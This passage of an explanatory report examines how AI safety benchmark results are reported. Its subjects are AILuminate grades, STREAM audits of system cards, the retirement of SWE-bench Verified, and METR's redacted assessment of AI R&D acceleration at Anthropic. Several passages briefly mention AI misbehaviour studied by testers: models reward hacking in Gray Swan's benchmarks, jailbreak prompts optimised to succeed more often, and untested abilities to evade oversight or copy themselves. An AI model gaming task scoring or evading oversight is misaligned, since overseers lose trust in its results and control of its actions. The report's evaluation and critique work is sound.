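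Their defence is that the reference systems go through the same evaluator, so the bias largely cancels out. That is only partly right, as the formula for judge errors from the Example Lab case shows. Suppose the evaluator catches every violation but also flags 1 percent of safe answers:

| System | True rate | Measured score | True ratio and grade | Measured ratio and grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
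| Reference | 1.0% | 1.99% | 1.0, Good | 1.0, Good |
| Strong system | 0.3% | 1.30% | 0.3, Very Good | 0.65, Good |
| Weak system | 3.5% | 4.47% | 3.5, Poor | 2.24, Fair |

False alarms move every ratio closer to 1, which makes strong systems look worse than they are and weak ones look better. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would also rule out an Excellent grade, because it is ten times the limit. None of the 15 systems on the English results page had an Excellent in September 2025, and without the evaluator's error rates, nobody outside MLCommons can tell how much of that is due to the systems themselves.

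The bias cancels even less if the evaluator makes more mistakes on some systems than on others. Fiedler found that another judge's error rate varied widely between systems.

### What companies may publish

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* sets out how companies may advertise a grade. Companies must name the system, the language, the full benchmark and its version, and give the date they read the result on MLCommons' website. These details give readers most of what they need to find the source, although the guidelines' sample footnote has a garbled date, "21 December 21, 2024".

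Companies may compare a grade only with other grades from the same version and language, and never with results from a different benchmark. They may combine several grades if they cite each one and explain the method, but they can't present the combination as an official result. A dataset that ranked the English and French grades together would be misleading and would break these rules.

MLCommons also bans anyone from publishing results from the demonstration and practice tests. This stops companies from advertising a flattering practice run as an official result, but it also stops independent researchers who get a much worse result on the practice prompts from publishing it as an AILuminate result. Developers who disagree with an official grade can email MLCommons and ask it to look into the grade, but MLCommons won't show them which answers failed.

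A grade applies to one fixed configuration. If a developer changes the model, the system prompt, a filter or the temperature, MLCommons treats the result as a different system, which the developer has to describe as untested. In the English results, Mistral Large 24.11 and Mistral's smaller Ministral 8B both got Fair through the API but Good with output moderation.

If MLCommons changes the prompts, it notes the change in a new release, and each official score stays tied to the release that produced it. MLCommons is less explicit about changes to the evaluator. Ghosh and colleagues expect to keep improving the evaluator, and they left the first results out of their paper because MLCommons might update those results when problems arose. The score a reader finds could therefore depend on the date of access, even within one version.

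Companies that cite results from a retired version must say that the results are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". MLCommons can publicly correct a company that breaks the rules or ban its system permanently. Readers cannot easily check whether the model on sale is still the one that MLCommons tested, and MLCommons relies partly on periodic declarations from developers.

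Companies can also stay out of the results. MLCommons's policy is to give developers notice and a practice test before it includes their systems. As of January 2026, the French results page listed three systems whose developers had prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results: xAI's Grok-3-Preview, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and NVIDIA's Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super. Naming them is good practice because it shows readers which results are missing.

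MLCommons reported in *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* that it had benchmarked 109 models by May 2026. Most probably have no public grade under their own names, since the English page listed 15 systems in September 2025 and the French page listed three in January 2026. All 15 English systems dated from 2024, so anyone choosing between newer models would have found no grades there to compare.

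### What a good grade supports

On the English results page, MLCommons says that a good grade means a system's risk is as low as the reference's or lower within the tested scope, "not that it is risk free". On the French page, it warns more bluntly that the tests "only have negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal problems, but a good result shows only that MLCommons hasn't found a critical one.

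A reader can conclude from the grade that, on the English AILuminate v1.0 benchmark as of September 2025, the evaluator flagged at most half as many answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as from the reference system. The grade doesn't establish that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is safe, or how often its users receive harmful answers.

MLCommons doesn't always keep to this boundary. Ghosh and colleagues want the overall grade to help non-experts with yes-or-no questions such as "Should I release this system?" In its FAQ, MLCommons describes Good as a "competitive" level of safety in one answer and as the "minimum acceptable" level in another. Only the first description fits the method, because if all small open models were dangerous, an equally dangerous chatbot would still get Good.

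Even a grade of Excellent would leave out a lot of information, because the overall grade gives every violation the same weight. Instructions for making nerve gas count as much as legal advice without a disclaimer, and a system with 120 violations of either kind would get Very Good in the invented example. The hazard grades would usually show the difference, but they depend on the category of the prompt, not of the answer. If a prompt about defamation leads a chatbot to explain how to commit fraud, the violation counts under defamation.

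The standard doesn't assess the accuracy of specialized advice, so wrong medical advice passes if it comes with a suitable disclaimer. A system that refuses every prompt also passes, because the benchmark doesn't measure usefulness. MLCommons acknowledges that a system could produce no hazardous answers and no useful ones, but considers this an outlier.

The test also doesn't include long conversations or skilled attackers. Ghosh and colleagues say that an expert who adapted to a specific model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the testing company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds of automatic optimisation. A separate test, the draft jailbreak benchmark, now measures how far a system's safety falls under attack. A good grade on the main benchmark doesn't show how a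 system would do on that test.

### The same weaknesses in 210 benchmarks

Most of these limits are common in safety testing. For their 2026 review, Yu and colleagues took a broad definition of AI safety, as work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They examined which risks each of the 210 benchmarks looks for, how it quantifies them, and how it connects its measurements to the real world. To classify the risks, they asked whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it:

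| Kind of risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | Jailbreaks with fixed prompts | 170 |
| Anticipated but not fully understood | Automated searches for new jailbreaks | 33 |
| Documented elsewhere but rarely tested as a safety risk | Failure on data unlike the training data | 5 |
| Unforeseen | Herd behaviour among several AI agents | 2 |

By this description, AILuminate belongs with the 170. Its fixed prompts can show how a chatbot handles hazards the developers thought of, but they are unlikely to reveal new ones.

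Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and that only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels. Benchmarks with ordered scales such as A to F often don't make clear whether the steps represent equal increases in harm. AILuminate avoids this particular problem because its steps measure frequency rather than severity, and a reader can at least look up where each step begins and ends.

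Yu and colleagues also object to treating a benchmark failure rate as the probability of harm in use. They recommend calling it an "observed frequency" and combining it with an estimate of how often users make requests like those in the benchmark. Suppose two chatbots both give violating answers to 1 percent of harmful prompts, but one receives a harmful prompt once in 100 messages and the other once in 1,000. They would have the same AILuminate score, even though the first would give a violating answer once in 10,000 messages and the second once in 100,000.

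AILuminate's register of possible failures includes the risk that the test doesn't reflect real use. It lists three remedies, including collecting prompts from systems with real users, but the developers adopted none of them. Privacy is a serious obstacle to collecting these prompts, and people rarely consent to researchers reading their questions about suicide or weapons.

### The case for a simple grade

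Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, argued at the launch that companies were building AI into their products with "no standardized way of evaluating product safety", as insideHPC reported. A buyer without a testing team can't do much with 12,000 labelled answers, but can ask why one supplier's grade is Poor and another's is Very Good. Mattson presented version 1.0 as a beginning, and AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports that he expected to find and fix problems over time.

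The official test runs all 12,000 prompts on every system, so a company can't leave out hazards its system handles badly. The company doesn't grade its own system's answers, and the system can't easily memorise the prompts beforehand. Few of the scores developers publish about their own models have all these advantages.

Coarse grades also suit a noisy measurement. If MLCommons ranked systems by score, readers would make too much of a gap between 1.1 and 1.2 percent, which the evaluator's errors could easily reverse. But grades hide large differences and exaggerate small ones at the boundaries, as with systems A and C. They work best for spotting systems that need a closer look. A buyer should worry about a Poor grade but take little reassurance from a Good one.

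A benchmark can publish a simple grade along with the numbers behind it. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 public benchmarks whose results others may reuse if they give credit. In the announcement, Gray Swan (2026) reports rates of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. The five models with the lowest rates, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, ranged from 0.7 to 9.5 percent. The highest of those five rates is more than 13 times the smallest, a difference that a shared label of "lowest" would have hidden.

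MLCommons could publish similar figures next to each grade without revealing any prompts. Readers would need the number of violating answers from both the tested system and the reference system, and the evaluator's error rates on a human-checked sample.

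## Developers' system cards: from test result to safety claim

MLCommons tests other organisations' chatbots and publishes only a grade, whereas a company that tests its own model can publish as much detail as it likes. Several leading developers describe their testing in a system card (also called a model card or model report), which they publish with a new model. Companies cite the scores in these cards as evidence of how dangerous a model is, so missing information about a score leaves a gap in the case for releasing the model.

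### How a score becomes a statement about risk

A developer begins with a threat, such as a model helping an untrained person carry out a biological attack. The developer chooses tests of skills that the person would need, runs the model on them, and compares its scores with a baseline, such as human experts' scores. Then the developer weighs all the results and states how serious it thinks the risk is.

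McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a company should write down along the way. STREAM is a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and its creators consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups, which follow the path from threat to conclusion:

| Step | Criteria | Evidence that can drop out |
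|---|---|---|
| Threat | 3 | Why the test matters for the threat; which results would rule a danger in or out; an example question and answer |
| Test and grading | 9 | Number of questions; answer format; who or what graded, and how often graders agreed |
| Running the model | 3 | Exact model version; active safeguards; prompts, tools and other settings |
| Results | 3 | Uncertainty; number of runs; results under other conditions |
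| Comparison | 5 | Who the human experts were, and how their test differed from the model's |
| Conclusion | 5 | What evidence would have changed it; time allowed for review; disagreements; expected progress |

No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, one set applies if people graded the answers and another if a model did.

The entry about safeguards is easy to overlook. If a model refuses half the questions on a biology test, its low score doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge. Anyone who later bypasses the safeguard will have a more capable assistant than the score suggested. Refusals on a capability test are therefore closer to missing data, unlike those on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses.

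STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A feeble test could meet every criterion if the company described it fully.

### Three system cards against the standard

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the spring 2025 cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each STREAM criterion lists elements, some of them marked as the minimum. A card gets partial credit if it has all the minimum elements, and full credit if it also has all or most of the others. Two of the three researchers usually scored each test separately, and then all three settled any differences. They also invited the companies to object.

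Taken together, the cards look fairly good. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one card met the criterion at least partly, and for 8, at least one met it fully. The total is 23 rather than 28, probably because the alternatives count once. But these counts combine results from different companies' cards. For any one test, the Gemini card met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria and the Claude card at most 11 of 23. The o3 card met 11 of 20 for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biology questions.

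None of the cards met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of these: an example question, full details of how the testers prompted the model, and a statement of what results would have led to a different conclusion. (Their paper numbers the first of these 1.i, 1.ii and 1.iii in different places. The STREAM checklist has it as 1.iii.)

All three scorers had helped to write STREAM. All three cards came out before it, so the results measure how far existing practice was from the standard and cannot show whether companies would follow it. Reed and colleagues picked cards that were unusually detailed for the time, and some other companies had published nothing comparable for their flagship models. The results are now well over a year old, and Reed and colleagues thought even then that reporting was becoming more detailed.

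### One result written out in full

The o3 card includes a result on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), in which a model troubleshoots problems in laboratory work. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio created the test. A careful researcher who found the result in Reed and colleagues' paper could write the record below. In the record, "look up" marks a detail that the paper's discussion doesn't repeat but the card may contain, and "undisclosed" marks one that Reed and colleagues did not find in the card.

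| Field | Entry | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Source locator | OpenAI, *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, released 16 April 2025 | Look up: page, file version, date of access |
| Test version | Early variant of VCT with a slightly different set of questions | Undisclosed: an example question |
| Denominator | None | Look up: number of questions |
| Model version | o3 | Look up: exact identifier, active safeguards |
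| Settings | Multiple choice with one correct answer | Undisclosed: full prompting details |
| Score | 59 percent | Undisclosed: labelled confidence interval |
| Comparison group | o1, also 59 percent; human experts | Look up: the experts' score and the format of their test |
| Conclusion | No difference between o3 and o1 on this test | Look up: OpenAI's overall risk judgment. Undisclosed: what results would have changed it |

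The answer format mattered most. SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the model has to pick out every correct option. When it tested both models that way, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format had reached their ceiling, so that format could no longer distinguish the two models. A reader who concluded from the card that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work would probably have underestimated o3's capability, and therefore its risk.

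SecureBio published the recommendation after the card came out, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not following it, and the card did state the format. But a dataset with only the columns "model", "benchmark" and "score" would list two o3 results for VCT, 59 and 44, and the lower one would come from the test that showed more progress.

Reed and colleagues run into the same difficulty. To show why human scores help, they add experts' results to Google's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro and find that the model beats the experts on three tests and may equal them on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts took the harder version and Gemini took the easier one, as stated in a note under the chart. Copying the two scores without that note makes the model look better against experts than it is.

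### SWE-bench Verified in safety decisions

OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in its safety work. Under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, the company tracks how well models can do software engineering on their own. A model that can do long technical work without help could also do more harm on its own.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, gives a model the code of an open-source project and a description of a bug or a missing feature. The model writes a change to the code, and hidden tests check that the change fixes the problem and breaks nothing else. Many of these problems were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each problem. In August 2024, it released 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified.

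Developers did not always run all 500 problems. OpenAI ran GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini on only 477, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models, while Epoch AI uses 484. A model that solves 358 of 477 problems scores 75.1 percent. On all 500, it would score 71.6 percent if it failed the other 23 and 76.2 percent if it solved them. That 4.6-point range is large for a benchmark on which the best published score rose by only 6 points, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, in the six months before OpenAI retired it.

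The slow rise in scores led OpenAI to examine whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by flaws in the benchmark. On 23 February 2026, it reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that at least 59.4 percent of the problems it had audited were flawed, and it advised other developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

The 59.4 percent doesn't describe the whole benchmark. OpenAI ran o3 on the problems 64 times and audited the 138 that it did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82:

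| Flaw | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation that the description doesn't mention | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The description doesn't include that name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another, the original programmers fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

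The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 percent of all 500. That is a minimum, because the audit left out 362 problems. The tests for those problems can't often reject correct solutions, since o3 passed them consistently, but they could accept bad ones, which an audit that starts from failures would miss. Tests seem to accept bad solutions often. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that pass the tests. METR doesn't treat this as a firm limit on what the agents can do, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would.

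OpenAI's other reason for retiring the benchmark was that models had seen the answers. The problems come from public projects, which are also training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the official solution or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI prints examples but doesn't say how many of the 500 problems this applied to. It also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its reviewers had thought almost impossible. Those 31 account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the preceding six months.

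Unfair tests make a model look less capable than it is, while memorised answers make it look more capable. Memorised answers are the concern when a score is used to advertise a model, but unfair tests are worse when a company is deciding whether the model is too dangerous to release, because the company might underestimate it. Nobody has published enough to say which effect was larger for any particular model.

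### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also switched its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* states that one purpose is to ground discussions of AI safety.

In July 2026, five months after making the recommendation, OpenAI withdrew it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, confirmed 200 as broken, and human engineers confirmed 249. OpenAI warned that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to release.

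A model can pass some of the tasks that the engineers called broken. The best model passed 587 tasks, or 80.3 percent. Even if it passed all 482 of the other tasks, it must also have passed at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers called broken. Some tests are so weak that an incomplete solution passes, and the model may have known or guessed some of the hidden requirements.

OpenAI's flaw rates for the two benchmarks cannot be compared fairly, because it screened every task in the newer one but only the problems that o3 had trouble with in the older one. It found flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems it examined in the older benchmark and in about 30 percent of the tasks in its replacement, which makes the replacement look about twice as sound. As a share of the whole older benchmark, however, the flaws it found come to 16.4 percent, which makes the older benchmark look sounder.

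### What to do with the old scores

Thousands of SWE-bench Verified scores are already in papers, system cards and databases. A dataset should keep them as published, because the runs took place and a 2025 system card is still an accurate record of the evidence OpenAI had that year. Marking each score as retracted would mislead readers into thinking that somebody had miscounted. It is better to attach a dated notice to the benchmark, with a link to the audit, and to list the number of problems attempted beside each score.

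Rescaling SWE-bench Verified scores to allow for the flawed problems, as Epoch AI does with FrontierMath, would be a mistake. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 83.6 percent, and the record would rise from 80.9 to 96.8 percent after rescaling. But GPT-5.2 solved problems that reviewers had thought almost impossible, so 83.6 percent isn't the true maximum.

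The best repair would be a second score that counts only the sound problems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* has results for 134 systems on each of the 500 problems, so anyone with a list of the 82 flawed problems could recompute all 134 scores in minutes. According to Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI has described a few of the flawed problems but has not released the list.

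Even clean scores on SWE-bench Verified would support only a narrow claim. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that the benchmark mostly tests simple bug fixes in well-known projects. Those tasks are quite different from the independent technical work that safety teams worry about.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Jatin Ganhotra's essay, which *Communications of the ACM* has accepted for publication, proposes a rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany the score wherever it goes and would contain:

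- how people reviewed the benchmark, and what they removed
- requirements that the tests assume but the task descriptions don't state
- what the makers did to stop answers leaking into training data
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score, if part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest.

Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' private benchmarks too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1 percent on its Expert-SWE (Internal) test, compared with 68.5 percent for the previous model. It gave no results for other companies' models and said nothing about what the test contains or who checked it. A reader can conclude at most that the new model did better than the old one on OpenAI's own test.

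Companies already disclose part of such a trail. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro score for GPT-5.5 carried a warning about memorisation, and that Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release that its checks had flagged some problems. Ganhotra objects that the companies still publish the scores. A footnote helps, but it tends to get left out when somebody copies the number. A second score that excludes the flagged problems would be much more useful, because people could copy that instead.

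The provenance trail mostly describes the benchmark, so a score also needs a record of the run that produced it. Martinez (2025) studied all 178 entries on two SWE-bench leaderboards, 99 of them on SWE-bench Verified. Entrants don't have to submit detailed documentation, so the design and origin of many systems are unclear, and even a perfect audit of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified wouldn't reveal them.

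Ganhotra's audit trail would also have revealed the main fault too late. OpenAI's reviewers approved the 500 problems in 2024, so a trail from that year would have shown three expert reviews per problem and looked reassuring. The flaws came to light after models had improved enough that their failures looked suspicious. An audit trail therefore needs dates, and someone has to keep updating it while the benchmark is in use.

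### What NIST and the EU ask for

NIST's draft AI 800-2 gives voluntary guidance on how to run and report such tests, mainly for technical staff who evaluate models. NIST announced the draft on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. In July, international guidance that builds on it still linked to the first draft, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

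The NIST draft covers choosing a benchmark, running the test and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through it practice by practice. Under the draft, evaluators should define what they want to find out, document the settings, look for bugs, quantify uncertainty and qualify their claims. They should consider publishing results for each test item as well as the totals. The draft lists the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. If OpenAI had published item-level results from its audits, the list of flawed problems would be public.

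The Princeton researchers want the draft to say more about repeated runs. It treats the number of attempts per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They point out that two agents can both succeed 70 percent of the time even if one fails the same tasks on every run and the other fails different ones each time. A developer can work around the first agent's failures but can't predict the second's.

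NIST's centre for AI testing follows some of this advice in its own reports. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, lists the centre's own tests and the developer's self-reported results as separate sources, and describes the benchmarks and test setup in appendices. The centre was called CAISI at the time and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), so citations of AI 800-2 should include the document number, not just the centre's name.

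The last step, from result to claim, has the least guidance. AAIMES Network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), by an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes how to interpret results. It also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards and refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing agents. STREAM covers conclusions, but its first version excludes uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model than with ordinary tools such as a search engine. A draft on those studies came out on 24 November 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February.

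The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns the AI Act's requirements for the most powerful models into specific commitments. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) describe it as a continuous cycle in which developers identify risks, assess their likelihood and severity, implement and document safeguards, monitor the model after release, and report serious incidents. The assessment covers what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and how the setting in which people use it affects the risk. Because developers have to document this whole process, a benchmark score can be only one part of the documentation.

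Public benchmarks supply little of the evidence that the Code requires. Prandi and colleagues used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six popular benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists. On average, 61.6 percent of the relevant questions concerned a tendency to make things up, and 31.2 percent concerned unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. This gap is less surprising given that the six benchmarks included general-knowledge tests such as MMLU and excluded coding benchmarks. Developers test for some of these abilities in private, so the evidence about the gravest risks will come largely from tests whose contents outsiders can't see.

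### Why developers withhold details

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. A question about weapons can contain dangerous information. A description of how testers got round a model's safeguards would help attackers do the same. Published questions end up in training data, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the Canadian industry department's website, accepts all three reasons. Reed and colleagues add that a company's methods for getting the best out of its model may be valuable to competitors. Developers are also short of time. McCaslin and colleagues note that several teams often run and review these tests under intense pressure to release the model.

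Each reason for withholding information covers only certain details. Danger justifies hiding most questions, but a company can still show what kind of question it asked by blanking out the name of a pathogen. A company can also keep a test set private to prevent contamination and still publish one example question, which reveals almost nothing about the rest. None of the safety reasons applies to the number of questions, the answer format, the confidence interval or the exact model version.

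ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer. Similarly, under STREAM, a company that withholds sensitive details should show them to an independent third party and print that party's statement in the system card, which then counts as meeting the criterion.

None of these reasons seems to apply to OpenAI's list of flawed SWE-bench problems. The problems and their solutions have been public for years, they contain nothing dangerous, and OpenAI has told everyone to stop using the benchmark.

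## Results whose inputs cannot be published: METR's Anthropic report and attested audits

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff from METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon chart, studied internal data at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This was a much larger version of the job that STREAM gives to independent third parties. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November.

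METR estimates that since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This matters for safety because a company whose AI speeds up the development of its successors could reach dangerous capabilities suddenly. But the estimate depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

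### A ratio of two slopes

The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI follows the method of Ho and colleagues but adds Anthropic's private tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method, describes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. AECI values aren't comparable with Epoch AI's because few results connect the internal tests to the public ones.

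To measure acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a break date and another to the scores after it:

acceleration = slope after the break ÷ slope before the break

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it estimated the earlier slope at about 13.6 points a year, based on eight models. At that rate, an acceleration ratio of 1.9 would mean about 25.8 points a year after the break. If a weaker result for one late model lowered the second slope by three points a year, the ratio would fall to 1.7. Models that don't beat the company's previous best don't directly affect the slope. Opus 4.7 scored below the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, so Anthropic left it out of the slope calculation.

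Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in its system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because METR added newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate, but that the internal models rule this out. If that is right, the finding depends heavily on data points that outsiders can't verify.

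The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists those points as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October, and an unreleased model from 2022. Anthropic gave METR these codenames and uses different ones internally. If Anthropic sells Model 3 under a product name, nobody outside the company will be able to match the two unless Anthropic discloses the connection.

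The index has also changed between system cards. Anthropic at first published it only as a plot, so abstatisticalconsulting had to read the values off the plot for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of 25. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the same consultant found that all the values on the new plot had shifted slightly. An AECI value should therefore be cited with the system card it came from, even for an old model.

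A second figure of 1.9 makes confusion more likely. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on the public index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, which is also a factor of 1.9. That result covers all developers and a break 18 months earlier. METR's main comparison period starts in March 2024, so nearly all of METR's "before" period comes after Epoch AI's break. Someone compiling a dataset with a column called "ECI acceleration" could easily record the two results as one confirmed finding.

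### What Anthropic could remove

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed information. METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but cut most of the supporting evidence, with the stated purpose of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

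METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says the table and the notes in the text together cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. This is clearly better than a blank field in Every Eval Ever, because readers learn that the evidence exists, that METR examined it and that it affected the result. But other analysts can't find a different explanation for a chart when they have only a description of it. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

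METR says that much of the withheld evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. It concedes that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal for questions this important.

METR's earlier reviews required less trust from readers than its November assessment, for which it had much deeper access but could publish much less of what it found. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR staff read the unredacted document and assessed five redactions, each labelled with a reason.

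According to passages quoted by thezvi, Anthropic also withheld from METR a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive, and about 15 staff interviews excluded certain topics. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR collected data and did some of the analysis. The benchmark scores are Anthropic's own, so the 1.9 is a third party's estimate from first-party data. Labeling it only "third-party" in a database would make it look more independent than it is.

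In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and give other developers a roadmap. The second reason is serious if rapid acceleration is the danger. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from the secrecy, and readers can't judge whether each redaction was necessary.

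METR is partly independent of Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. Its dependence on future access could make it reluctant to offend them, but METR publicly criticised Anthropic's own account of the same subject.

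### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

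The public sentence was technically defensible, since 1.97 is below 2, but it left readers with the wrong impression. Someone who knew only that the factor was below 2 might have imagined 1.2 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

The difference mattered for a safety decision. METR staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but they thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

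### Who can check which claim

The claims in METR's report differ in how far an outsider can test them:

| Claim | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| METR estimated a ratio of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Anyone, from METR's page |
| The plotted scores give about that ratio | Anyone who reads the points off the chart and refits the lines, though only roughly |
| The scores of the unreleased models are right | Anthropic, and METR as far as the internal scores and sample tasks allowed |
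| Faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up | People with Anthropic's compute records |
| The use of AI caused most of the speed-up | METR and Anthropic can weigh the evidence, but neither can settle it |

A reader can safely report that METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's internal index, partly from unreleased models. The interval is well above 1, so the estimate points to a real acceleration on the index unless the data or the fitted lines are seriously wrong. It doesn't show that Anthropic's research as a whole runs 1.9 times as fast, because the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to verify. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that public scores have a similar limitation, since progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much.

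METR lists reasons its estimate of the acceleration could be wrong in either direction. The estimate may be too high if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, or if causes other than AI contributed more than METR thinks. It may be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if the index has missed some of the models' growing effect in the real world.

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. That range expresses the opinion of most of the staff on the project, although thezvi labels it "CI", for confidence interval. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 comes from the calculation.

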